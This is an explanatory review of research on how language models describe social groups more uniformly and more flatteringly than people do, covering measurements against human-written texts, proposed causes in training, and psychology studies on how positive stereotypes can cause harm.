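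## How do the model's descriptions compare with what people write?

People stereotype one another, so a model trained on their writing might just be repeating their stereotypes. To check this, several teams have compared models' descriptions with ones that people wrote. The models' descriptions are kinder and more alike than people's. Most of these studies find that the models' descriptions are less varied for every group, including White Americans, but one also finds a larger loss of variety for minority groups.

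### What the volunteers wrote

Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022), in *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, recruited Black and White Americans through the paid research platform Prolific. Each participant wrote as themselves and as an imagined person of the other race and same gender. White participants stereotyped and generalized more than Black participants, and the descriptions of an imagined Black person contained the most stereotypes.

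Cheng and colleagues compared these texts with personas they generated with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For each text, they calculated the percentage of words that appeared in Ghavami and Peplau's lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. The generated personas had a higher percentage of listed words than the human texts. GPT-4 used more words from the Black list in its Black personas and more from the White list in its White personas.

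The models used stereotypes more often than the volunteers did, but their personas contained only the listed words that sound positive or neutral. The volunteers used a wider range of the listed words, including negative ones, so the models weren't just copying people.

GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes in its White personas than in its Black personas, because it called people of both races "tall" and "athletic". One persona begins, "A white man is generally tall and athletic". Counting words from a list doesn't distinguish a stereotype from an ordinary remark about someone's build.

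That example also suggests that the model and the volunteers weren't given quite the same prompt. The volunteers were asked for a first-person text that didn't state the writer's race, but this persona is in the third person and states it immediately. It probably came from one of the plainer prompts, which invite remarks about height and build. This difference may explain some of the extra listed words.

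### 3,200 people and four models

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) measured variety directly. They were responding to proposals to save money by having language models answer surveys in place of people.

The study covered 16 identities, defined by race (Black, White and Asian), gender (women, men and nonbinary people), race and gender together (Black and White men and women), generation (Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z) and disability (ADD or ADHD, impaired vision, and no disability). For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants.

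The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Each was told to "speak from the perspective of" a person with a given identity and answered every question 100 times. One question was about what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Two more were about political opinions on topics where the groups being compared tend to disagree. For race and gender, the models also did short tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive.

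The researchers deleted explicit identity words from the answers and measured variety in four ways:

1. the share of words and two-word phrases in an answer that appear in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers
2. the average cosine distance between two answers, which is one minus their cosine similarity
3. the total variance of the embeddings, or how widely they spread around their average
4. the number of points on a five-point scale that appear at least once among the 100 answers

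All four models gave less varied answers than people did, by nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. When the models answered as a nonbinary person, they often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. The nonbinary participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they".

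The four measures are less independent than they look. If every embedding has length 1, as some embedding programs ensure, the second and third measures are the same number:

average cosine distance = total variance = n(1 − |m|²) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers and m is the average of their embeddings.

In the fourth measure, participants placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. Two people who write nearly the same thing may place it differently, which adds variety only to the human results. Like the counts of different items in *CULTURE-GEN*, the measure also doesn't account for how often each point appears.

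One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that up to eight per set came from a chatbot. This flaw probably has the opposite effect, because such answers would tend to make the human texts look more like the models'. The true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one.

Wang and colleagues argue that the consequences of flattening are especially harmful for marginalized groups, because others have so often portrayed them as one-dimensional. Their measurements show a general loss of variety, which also affects White men and people without disabilities, but don't establish that minority groups lose more.

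### Whose picture of the group?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers were closer to what members wrote or to what outsiders imagined. They used six measures of closeness on each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per question, but these comparisons aren't independent because the measures overlap.

On the question about life in America, the answers for White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. The researchers suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. This might also help explain why ChatGPT wrote so many stories about privilege when Lee and colleagues asked it to write about a White American man.

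The groups ranked differently on the two political questions. Of 48 comparisons for each group, GPT-4's answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it couldn't fully see "the images of crowds at the border". The tasks about offensive messages and similar topics showed no such effect.

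### Three attempted remedies

Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre to bring the answers closer to what members write. Online text often comes with its author's name but seldom with the author's race, so a name might prompt the model to draw on text *by* members of a group instead of text *about* them. For Black men and women, names usually narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Exceptions included Llama 2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. The test used only two names per group.

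To make GPT-4's descriptions more varied, the researchers raised its temperature from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4, its answers turned into nonsense. They matched people's answers in their share of rare words and phrases but were still less varied by the other three measures.

The third remedy was to leave out the demographic label. Some designers name a group only to get a wider range of ideas, for instance about the harm a new app could do. Wang and colleagues replaced the labels with personality types, star signs, political leanings or short invented biographies. In every model, at least one of these alternatives produced a range at least as wide as the demographic labels did. The biographies usually produced the widest range, although GPT-4 often repeated details from them, which inflated one of the scores.

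### One model against many people

The comparison between models and people has a basic problem: one model gives 100 answers, while 100 different people give one answer each. Suppose 100 people each describe an imaginary Islander. Their descriptions differ for two reasons:

total variance = variance between writers + average variance within a writer

The human descriptions vary because the writers have different ideas about Islanders and because each writer would write something different on another day. Repeated answers from one model contain only the second kind of variation. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points out that more answers from the same model are repeated samples from one system, not additional independent respondents. One person writing 100 descriptions would probably repeat themselves too, but Wang and colleagues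 didn't ask anyone to do this.

Using several models helps less than one might hope. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) compared 34 models with 106 people on a task that didn't involve social groups. The people had one minute to list words beginning with F. The prompts gave each model a participant's age, education and number of correct words.

| Source of the 106 lists | Different words in total |
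|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model | 226 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 158 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| A randomly chosen model for each list | 179 on average |

A mix of the models didn't even match the best single model, because they all use many of the same words. On average, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary of a pair of models also appeared in the larger one.

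*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found a similar pattern in grammar. Twelve *New York Times* writers differed more from one another than from a language model, and the models hardly differed from each other. One would expect this if a model writes like an average of many people.

Some loss of variety is therefore normal for every group. If a company wants to replace 100 survey participants with 100 answers from a model, this general loss is exactly what it needs to know about. But to find out whether a model treats minority groups *worse*, one has to compare the size of the loss between groups:

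extra loss = (people's variety − model's variety) for the minority group − (people's variety − model's variety) for White people

If the result is positive, the model has removed more variety from the minority group's descriptions.

### Personas matched to real people

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected the texts that this calculation needs. They recruited 141 people in the United States and excluded answers that seemed to be copied or written by AI, which left 126 participants. Each answered the same six questions that the researchers gave the models, for a total of 756 texts. (The paper says they had to write at least 500 words per answer in a survey of up to 30 minutes. That would take 100 words a minute, so perhaps the limit was 500 characters.)

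GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered as each participant, using four prompts that gave between one and six facts about the person. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 texts. The people's answers had an average diversity score of 1.910. The models' answers averaged 1.621 when the prompt gave only race and 1.713 when it gave the full profile.

For the race-only prompts, the researchers also report the scores by group:

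| Group | People | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 | 12% |
| Black | 1.878 | 1.388 | 26% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.974 | 1.190 | 40% |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 | 40% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 | 42% |

The scores for people's writing are all close together, so real differences in variety can't explain the models' ranking. Comparing a few models with many people can't explain it either, because that problem applies to every row. For Hispanic Americans, the extra loss of variety is (1.974 − 1.190) − (1.917 − 1.684), or about 0.55.

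This is the clearest evidence that models remove more variety from descriptions of minority groups. Lutz and colleagues' results also suggest this, but they compared groups only within the models' output. Without comparable texts written by people, they can't rule out a real difference between the groups.

The table still calls for caution, since each group has only 21 to 28 participants and the scores have no margins of error. The probable doubling of the scores, mentioned earlier, wouldn't affect the percentages. The models' distinctive words include the groups' names, so the researchers evidently didn't remove the names for the word test. If they also kept the names when measuring diversity, the repetition could make some groups' texts look more alike. The breakdown also covers only prompts that specified race alone, so the extra loss might be smaller with a full profile.

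The researchers also report higher "novelty" scores for minority personas, but these aren't separate evidence. The formula compares the average distance between a group's texts with the average for all texts, so a very uniform group automatically gets a high novelty score.

### Benevolent bias

The models' texts were also more positive than the people's for every racial group, and the difference was especially large for minority groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas' texts averaged 0.81 and the Hispanic participants' texts averaged 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", meaning uniformly positive portrayals that hide stereotypes such as strength through struggle or pride in one's culture.

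Participants of every race mostly wrote about everyday matters, and their most characteristic words included "people", "work", "time" and "like". Compared with White participants' answers, the distinctive words in each minority group's answers included "analytical" and "tech" for Black participants and "math", "anime" and "student" for Asian participants. "Math" might well be considered a stereotype, but Asian participants used it themselves, so a stereotypical word isn't necessarily false or one that only outsiders would write.

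Models can also be harsher than people when the task is different. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how five open models and 193 people judged 50 social groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. Different models wrote the flattering personas, so the results don't conflict, but they do mean that a kind description isn't proof of a favorable view.

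### Larger differences between groups

Models can understate the differences within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found this pattern in simulated answers to opinion surveys. Political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10% among real Americans, so a much smaller share of the variation was among people with the same politics. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated people built from fixed demographic profiles.

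Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, read the probability of each answer from the model instead of sampling answers repeatedly. They asked GPT-4 and three Llama models about abortion and immigration for 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion, and found far less variety in the answers than in a survey of about 6,500 Americans. The survey had only about 16 people per combination on average. A combination with only one person can't show any disagreement, so the survey probably understates how much people in such narrow groups disagree. None of these three results is specific to minority groups.

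*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses another baseline, government statistics. Four models invented more than 1.5 million workers in 41 American occupations, from prompts that didn't specify race or gender. In the typical occupation, GPT-4 gave 99% of the workers the same gender. Gemini 2.5 came close to the real variety of races overall, but made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

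This study measures how often models depict each group, not how similar they make the members of one group, and the distortions it found don't simply favor White people. Averaged across models and occupations, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low. But there are far fewer Black workers to begin with, so the smaller drop left almost none in many occupations.

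## Why would a model describe some groups more uniformly than others?

Models describe nearly every group with less variety than people do, and some studies find that this loss of variety is greatest for minority groups. The two findings may have different causes, because a loss that affected every group equally would not make one group look more uniform than another.

Researchers have suggested four main causes. One, training on people's preferences, probably makes everything a model writes less varied. The other three could affect some groups more than others: a shortage of text about a group, text that names a group mainly when its identity is the subject, and safety training that removes insults but leaves compliments. All four are hard to check for GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published its training text or, as Cheng and colleagues point out, its methods for reducing bias.

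### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result is a "base model", which companies then train further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference optimization, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer.

Models seem to lose most of the variety in their answers during preference optimization. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO, a common form of preference optimization, reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, repeated answers after DPO all meant the same thing. Some of this uniformity is expected, because many factual questions have only one right answer.

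Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that every stage of training after the base model reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can either raise or lower variety, and that some models' answers are more varied than they should be. Like the first paper, it reports that preference optimization reduces variety.

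Why would people's preferences have this effect? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame "typicality bias", the tendency to prefer familiar text. They model the rating of an answer like this:

rating = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer in the base model) + noise

If α is above zero, people give higher ratings to more typical answers of the same quality. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public set of ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters found the more typical answers more helpful. However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. Raters may have disliked some unusual answers because they were confusing, which would inflate α.

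The next step is mathematical. If several answers are equally good, preference optimization ideally changes their probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, much as they do at a lower temperature.

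Suppose a base model makes 50% of the imaginary Islanders doctors, 25% lawyers and 25% teachers. With γ = 3, the program cubes these numbers and rescales them, which gives 80%, 10% and 10%. The probability of differentiation falls from 0.63 to 0.34.

This general cause can also widen a gap between groups. If the base model divides the Mainlanders equally among the three occupations, cubing changes nothing, and their probability of differentiation stays at 0.67. The gap between the two peoples grows from 0.04 to 0.33, even though the training treated them identically. But if the base model favors one occupation for each people, a large enough γ will give everyone in each group the same job, and the gap will disappear.

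*Verbalized Sampling* doesn't compare social groups, so it leaves open whether this happens with real ones. In Lee's tests on GPT-4o mini, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 slightly raised the racial gap and slightly lowered the gender gap, so the effect of temperature doesn't seem to follow a simple rule.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers another general explanation. It argues that training models to follow instructions leaves them unable to sample properly, whereas researchers who simulate survey respondents often blame narrow results on gaps in the training text or on social bias. A model might correctly state that 10% of Islanders are teachers, yet make every Islander it invents a doctor. This could explain why simulated populations are too uniform, but not why some groups would be affected more.

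Example texts can matter as well as ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories that an open model was trained on after its base training. Their finding shows that a cliché can come from a small set of texts. A few thousand stories about minority characters who overcome hardship could have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, though this is speculation.

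### Less text about some groups

A model may have seen fewer texts about some groups, and less varied ones. A small set of texts can easily leave out people with unusual lives. If 1% of Islanders keep bees, the chance that 100 texts about random Islanders include no beekeeper is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 texts, it is about 0.004%.

If this account is right, groups with less training text will have more uniform descriptions, and the difference will already exist in the base model. A weakness of the account is that models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on text about many beekeepers and some Islanders can write about an Islander who keeps bees, even if no such person appears in that text.

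Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that gaps and biases in the data are the initial cause of lost diversity, and that models then amplify the dominant patterns. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that training text underrepresents minorities, but doesn't measure this itself. In the paper's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the prompt didn't specify the nurse's gender, the model usually wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. This shows which characters the model produces by default, while most tests of homogeneity bias name a group and measure how much the descriptions of its members vary.

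The simplest version of the theory, in which more text means more variety, doesn't fit the results in *CULTURE-GEN*. GPT-4 mostly named slightly fewer different items for countries that training text mentioned more often. However, GPT-4's actual training text may have differed from the text used for these counts, and the number of mentions doesn't measure how varied they are.

### Text that names a group when identity is the subject

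The problem could also arise because writers name the group more often in texts about identity than in other texts. Suppose there are 1,000 texts about individual Islanders. Fifty are about being an Islander, and 950 are about other things, such as chess or tax law. Writers use the word "Islander" in all of the first 50 but in only 50 of the other 950. Half of the texts that contain the word are then about identity, compared with 5% of all the texts. A model that learns what usually surrounds the word will write about identity far too often.

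This account predicts that explicit labels will produce more identity themes than subtler cues. Several results fit this prediction. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, surnames and interviews led to less stereotyped descriptions than labels did. In the personas that Cheng and colleagues collected, the words that distinguished nonbinary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations", so these descriptions seem to focus on being nonbinary.

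This explanation also makes the more awkward prediction that the unmarked group should get the narrowest stories of all when a prompt names it. If writers mention that someone is a Mainlander in all 50 texts about Mainlander identity, but in only five of the other 950, then 91% of the texts that contain the label are about identity.

ChatGPT's texts about White Americans partly support this account, since they include many stories about privilege and cover a fairly narrow range of topics. But they were still the most varied by cosine similarity, which the account doesn't predict. It also can't easily explain the chef stories that Lee and colleagues collected, where the gap remained even though the plot had nothing to do with identity. The account seems to explain what the descriptions contain better than how alike they are.

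### Safety training that removes only insults

Companies also train models to avoid offensive answers. Cheng and colleagues read the rating instructions that OpenAI had published for an earlier set of models and found that the criterion closest to stereotyping was "Denigrates a protected class". A rater who applied this criterion literally would mark down "lazy" and "criminal" but pass "resilient" and "petite".

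Such a filter could easily affect some groups more than others, because it removes more traits from groups with worse reputations. Suppose a base model uses ten equally common traits for each of two peoples, and six of the Islanders' traits are insulting, compared with two of the Mainlanders'. Removing every insult leaves the Islanders with four traits and the Mainlanders with eight. The probability of differentiation, which was 0.90 for both groups, falls to 0.75 for the Islanders and 0.88 for the Mainlanders.

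This predicts flattering, repetitive portrayals of groups that people have often insulted, and GPT-4's personas fit the flattering part of that prediction well. Training may also *add* praise. Cheng and colleagues suspect that attempts to reduce bias led GPT-3.5 to use "leader" and "powerful" in its descriptions of Black people, a group that has historically lacked power.

Cheng and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the cause because they used different models from the ones in OpenAI's document. They also mention the simpler possibility that the models reproduce modern attitudes. According to one account they cite, people's ethnic stereotypes have become more frequent but less negative. A model could learn compliments from text that reflects these stereotypes, without any filter.

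There is some evidence that safety training can reduce variety. Dhingra cites research in which it reduced demographic and cultural diversity, and other research in which reward models, which stand in for human raters, penalized African American English. Penalizing one group's dialect would remove a way of writing about that group in particular. But neither result measures how similar the descriptions of each group are.

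### Are the next words more predictable?

The most direct evidence comes from the probabilities a model computes before each word. If descriptions of Black people are more alike, perhaps the model has fewer likely words to choose from at each step. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is:

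entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Each p is the probability of one possible next word, and the result is in bits. For example:

- Islanders, 90% "sailor" and 10% "teacher": −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits
- Mainlanders, 50% "sailor" and 50% "teacher": −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

The Islander's occupation is easier to guess, so its entropy is lower. A certain choice has an entropy of zero.

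Lee and Jeon showed four models 60 computer-generated faces, half Black and half White, and collected 50 stories of 50 tokens for each face. At each position, they recorded the 20 most likely tokens and computed their entropy, then averaged it over each story. A negative number in the table means the model's token choices were more predictable for Black people, or for women.

| Model | Black people minus White people | Women minus men |
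|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.039 | −0.022 |
| Llama-3.2 | −0.055 | −0.087 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.006 (not significant) | 0.008 (not significant) |
| Ovis1.6 | 0.019 | −0.003 (not significant) |

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2 matched the prediction for both race and gender. GPT-4o mini showed no clear difference in entropy, and Ovis1.6 was less predictable for Black people. Lee and Jeon also tested Lee and colleagues' proposal that the difference grows as a story gets longer, and found little evidence for it in GPT-4 Turbo.

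Even the significant differences are small. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 1.07 bits per token for White people and 1.03 for Black people. Over 50 tokens, the difference adds up to about 2 bits, as if the model had a quarter as many equally likely stories to choose from for Black people. That would still be roughly 3 quadrillion stories, compared with 13 quadrillion for White people, so it is hard to see how this difference alone could make the stories about Black people noticeably alike.

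Results from GPT-4o mini raise a further doubt. When Lee tested the model with the same kind of faces, its stories about women were clearly more alike than its stories about men, but its entropy was practically the same for both.

Lee and Jeon later abandoned the explanation. In May 2025 they posted a revised version of the paper, titled *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, which uses text prompts instead of faces. Most of the six models they tested showed homogeneity bias, but entropy differed very little between groups. Dhingra's 2026 paper still cites Lee and Jeon for the first version's conclusion that text about minorities is more predictable.

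Texts can be more alike even if each word is just as hard to predict, because entropy, like the probability of differentiation, treats all different words as equally different. Suppose the next word for an Islander is equally likely to be "boat", "ship", "vessel" or "dinghy", and for a Mainlander "piano", "court", "goal" or "orchid". The entropy is 2 bits in both cases, but the Islander's story will involve a boat whichever word is chosen. Averaging over 50 tokens also gives the word that decides the plot the same weight as a comma.

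The revised result therefore counts against one mechanism, in which the model has fewer likely words to choose from. It doesn't rule out any of the four causes, because each could narrow the range of meanings without making individual words more predictable.

### Stereotypes in reasoning models

Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can measure those steps too. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and usually respond faster when the pairings fit common associations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026, but this paragraph uses the September 2025 preprint.

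Lee and Lai counted the tokens in models' reasoning instead of timing people. They might tell a model to put men in the category "career", then ask it to categorize "Steve". In another run, they would tell it to put men in the category "family". In their illustration, the first task takes 64 reasoning tokens and the second takes 192. They ran ten such tests, each with 20 wordings of the prompt, on five models.

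OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the pairing went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more in most tests. In all the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the pairing fit the stereotype. The other four models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the extra length isn't specific to social groups.

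These results concern the strength of associations. They can't show how varied a model's descriptions are, because the instructions fix the correct answer and the model only chooses between two categories. The same limit applies to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that reasoning weakened some stereotyped word associations.

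The refusals are more relevant to the safety-training explanation. Nearly all of them occurred in the tests that paired Black and White Americans with pleasant or unpleasant words. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals were for pairings that went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's were for pairings that fit it. Lee and Lai attribute this to differences in how the companies trained their models. If they are right, safety training can affect some groups much more than others, and in different directions at different companies.

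### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the training text and left everything else the same. To find out whether the text causes the gap, researchers would have to train identical models on three collections. The first would have the usual imbalance between groups, the second would have equally many texts about each group, and the third would also match the range of subjects in those texts. If the gap disappeared with the second collection, the cause would be the amount of text about each group, but if it disappeared only with the third, the cause would be the subjects those texts cover.

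Each model would then go through the same fine-tuning and preference training, and the researchers would measure how varied its descriptions were after every stage. A gap already present in the base model couldn't come from human raters. A gap that appeared only after preference training would suggest that the raters or the safety rules caused it, although the training might also have magnified a difference too small to detect in the base model.

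Training several large models from scratch is expensive, but small ones might be enough for a first test. A cheaper option is to run the same persona prompts on an open model whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. This would show when the gap appears, but it couldn't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its subject matter.

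## How can a flattering description be a harmful stereotype?

Psychologists have found several ways in which positive stereotypes can harm the people they describe, even though most people would rather read that their group is resilient than that it is lazy. Safety training that removes the insults and leaves the compliments may therefore leave harmful stereotypes in place. Cheng and colleagues used this research to argue that GPT-4's flattering personas are a problem. Some of the research is much more convincing than the rest. The experiments also used remarks and articles that seemed to come from people, so applying the results to text from a language model requires a further inference.

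### "I know all Asians are good at math"

A compliment about a group can make its members feel interchangeable. Siy and Cheryan (2013), in *When Compliments Fail to Flatter*, tested this with 41 Asian American students born in the United States. Each student had to divide a packet of math problems and a packet of English problems with a White partner who was secretly helping the researchers. The partner gave every student the math packet, but first told some of them, "I know all Asians are good at math."

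The students who heard the compliment rated their partner more negatively (3.57 compared with 2.69, on a scale from 1 to 7). They felt more strongly that the partner saw them only as a member of their race (5.48 compared with 4.06), and this feeling statistically accounted for about half of the difference in ratings. They were also more angry, annoyed and offended, though probably only mildly, since their average was 2.81 out of 7.

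To test whether people just dislike being told what they are good at, Siy and Cheryan asked 71 Asian Americans to imagine a classmate or other acquaintance praising them. Some read a remark such as "Asians are pretty hardworking", and others read the same remark with "You are" in place of "Asians are". Those who read the remark about Asians disliked the speaker more (4.78 compared with 4.13). In another experiment, women disliked a man or colleague more when that person called women nurturing or cooperative than when the person didn't.

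The reaction depends on culture. Among 156 Asian American students, those born in the United States and those born in Asia felt equally reduced to their race by the compliment, but only the US-born students clearly disliked the speaker more for it. Siy and Cheryan attribute this to American culture putting more value on standing apart from one's group. In research described in *Women resent compliments about communality at work* (2022), Devon Proudfoot and colleagues likewise trace women's resentment of such praise to a Western desire for autonomy.

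This is the best-supported harm. Siy and Cheryan found it in two groups and with six stereotypes, and other researchers have found similar results. In a 2008 study by Alexander Czopp, for example, Black participants thought less of a White man who praised Black people as athletes. The samples are small, though, and many participants only imagined the conversation.

GPT-4 wrote that a Black woman's hair was a crown from "generations of strong Black women", which attributes even her hair to the group. But a reader may mind this less than the students minded their partner's remark, because the persona describes an imaginary woman, not the reader. A chatbot that learned a user's ethnicity and then praised their math ability would be much closer to the experiment.

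### High expectations

Praise can also create a standard that people struggle to meet. Cheryan and Bodenhausen, in *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance* (2000), gave a math test to 49 Asian American women who cared about doing well in math. Before the test, each woman filled in one of three questionnaires. One asked about her race, including whether other people thought well of it, another asked the same questions about her gender, and the third asked about her as an individual.

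The women who had answered questions about their race correctly solved 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for those asked about themselves and 81% for those asked about gender. The women asked about race also reported more trouble concentrating. Cheryan and Bodenhausen concluded that these women had choked under the pressure of other people's expectations.

The main comparison involves only 16 women in each group. The gap is 12 percentage points, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 21 points. A study of this size can reliably detect only very large effects, of about one standard deviation.

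A year earlier, Margaret Shih, Todd Pittinsky and Nalini Ambady had found the opposite effect in Asian American women, who did better in math after questions that hinted at their ethnicity. The two results are compatible if a subtle hint gives people confidence while an open reminder makes them worry about failing. Shih, Ambady and colleagues found some support for this in *Stereotype performance boosts* (2002), where Asian American students did better after a subtle reminder than after a blatant one. In a second experiment, words related to the stereotype raised students' scores when the words flashed by too fast to notice, and lowered their scores when the students could see the words.

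Larger replications have cast doubt on the subtle half of this theory. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 158 Asian women and found no significant effect on accuracy. The predicted pattern appeared only after they dropped the women who didn't know the stereotypes about math. Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 139 more and found no effect even among women who knew the stereotypes. The women with no reminder scored highest, at 50%, compared with 46% for those reminded of being Asian.

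Neither team tested whether openly reminding people of the stereotype makes them perform worse under pressure. The closest large test concerns "stereotype threat", the fear of confirming a *negative* stereotype. In a 2005 experiment with 45 women, this fear lowered math scores by 0.82 standard deviations. When eight teams repeated the experiment with 822 women for the *Registered Replication Report* by Stoevenbelt and colleagues, the effect was 0.006, practically zero.

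*Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a review of 212 experiments. Murphy defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, arguing that the effect on women's math scores has faded because the stereotype itself has weakened, while the effect of stereotypes about Black people's intelligence has not faded. That could be true, but *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a 2026 commentary on the replications, reasonably calls for a theory that specifies in advance when the effect should appear. The idea that a flattering stereotype can hurt performance is plausible, but it will have little evidence behind it until someone repeats Cheryan and Bodenhausen's experiment with many more people.

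Other people may hold members of a positively stereotyped group to a higher standard. In a 1998 study by Ho, Driscoll and Loosbrock, graders gave Asian American students fewer points than White students for an equally poor math test. Walzer and Czopp found a similar effect for the stereotype that women are naturally good with children. Participants imagined being jurors in the trial of a parent who had accidentally left a baby in a hot car, where it died. They blamed a mother more than a father and rated her as a less competent parent. These two studies don't depend on a brief reminder changing someone's test score, so the failed replications of that effect don't count against them.

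"Intelligence" was one of the words that helped a classifier identify GPT-4's personas of Asian women, although it didn't pass the stricter significance test. If readers come to expect intelligence from every Asian woman, one who struggles with math may seem to have failed both at math and at being what an Asian woman is supposed to be.

### Praise that doesn't look like prejudice

Readers may also let compliments pass without questioning them. In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) wrote fake newspaper articles about a study in a leading journal. One article reported that Black people scored higher than White people on tests of athletic ability, even in childhood. Another reported that they scored lower on tests of intelligence. Of the 27 students who read the athletics article, 12 said it was biased, compared with 17 of the 23 who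 read the intelligence article.

Some of this gap may have nothing to do with flattery. Students may have accepted the athletics claim because they already believed it or had seen many Black athletes on television. In a second experiment, though, the intelligence article also upset readers more than an article about the seabed did, while the athletics article did not.

Kay and colleagues then measured how the articles affected other beliefs. After reading one of the three, 142 students rated how much nature explains any differences between Black and White people, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("mostly"). The researchers repeated this experiment with new students. Another experiment, with 95 American adults, used a negative article about violence instead of intelligence. Participants rated how likely various men were to cheat or commit a crime, based on short profiles, some with typically Black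 names.

| Average rating, from 1 to 9 | Athletics article | Negative article | Seabed article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature explains Black–White differences | 6.04 | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| The same, repeated with new students | 6.97 | 5.77 | 5.67 |
| Men with Black names would cheat or commit crimes | 5.27 | 4.49 | 4.43 |

The flattering article strengthened readers' belief in inborn differences, a form of essentialism, but the insulting one did not. An article about Black athletes also made readers more suspicious of Black men than an article about Black violence did. Kay and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are linked in memory, so thinking of one brings others to mind. People suppress these thoughts when they notice prejudice, but a compliment doesn't make them wary.

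Averaging the first two rows suggests that the athletics article raised belief in inborn differences by about 1.1 points compared with the seabed article, with a margin of error of about 0.7. That is decent evidence for an effect in these two samples. The evidence for the crime result is weaker because it comes from a single experiment. Nobody outside the original team appears to have replicated either result.

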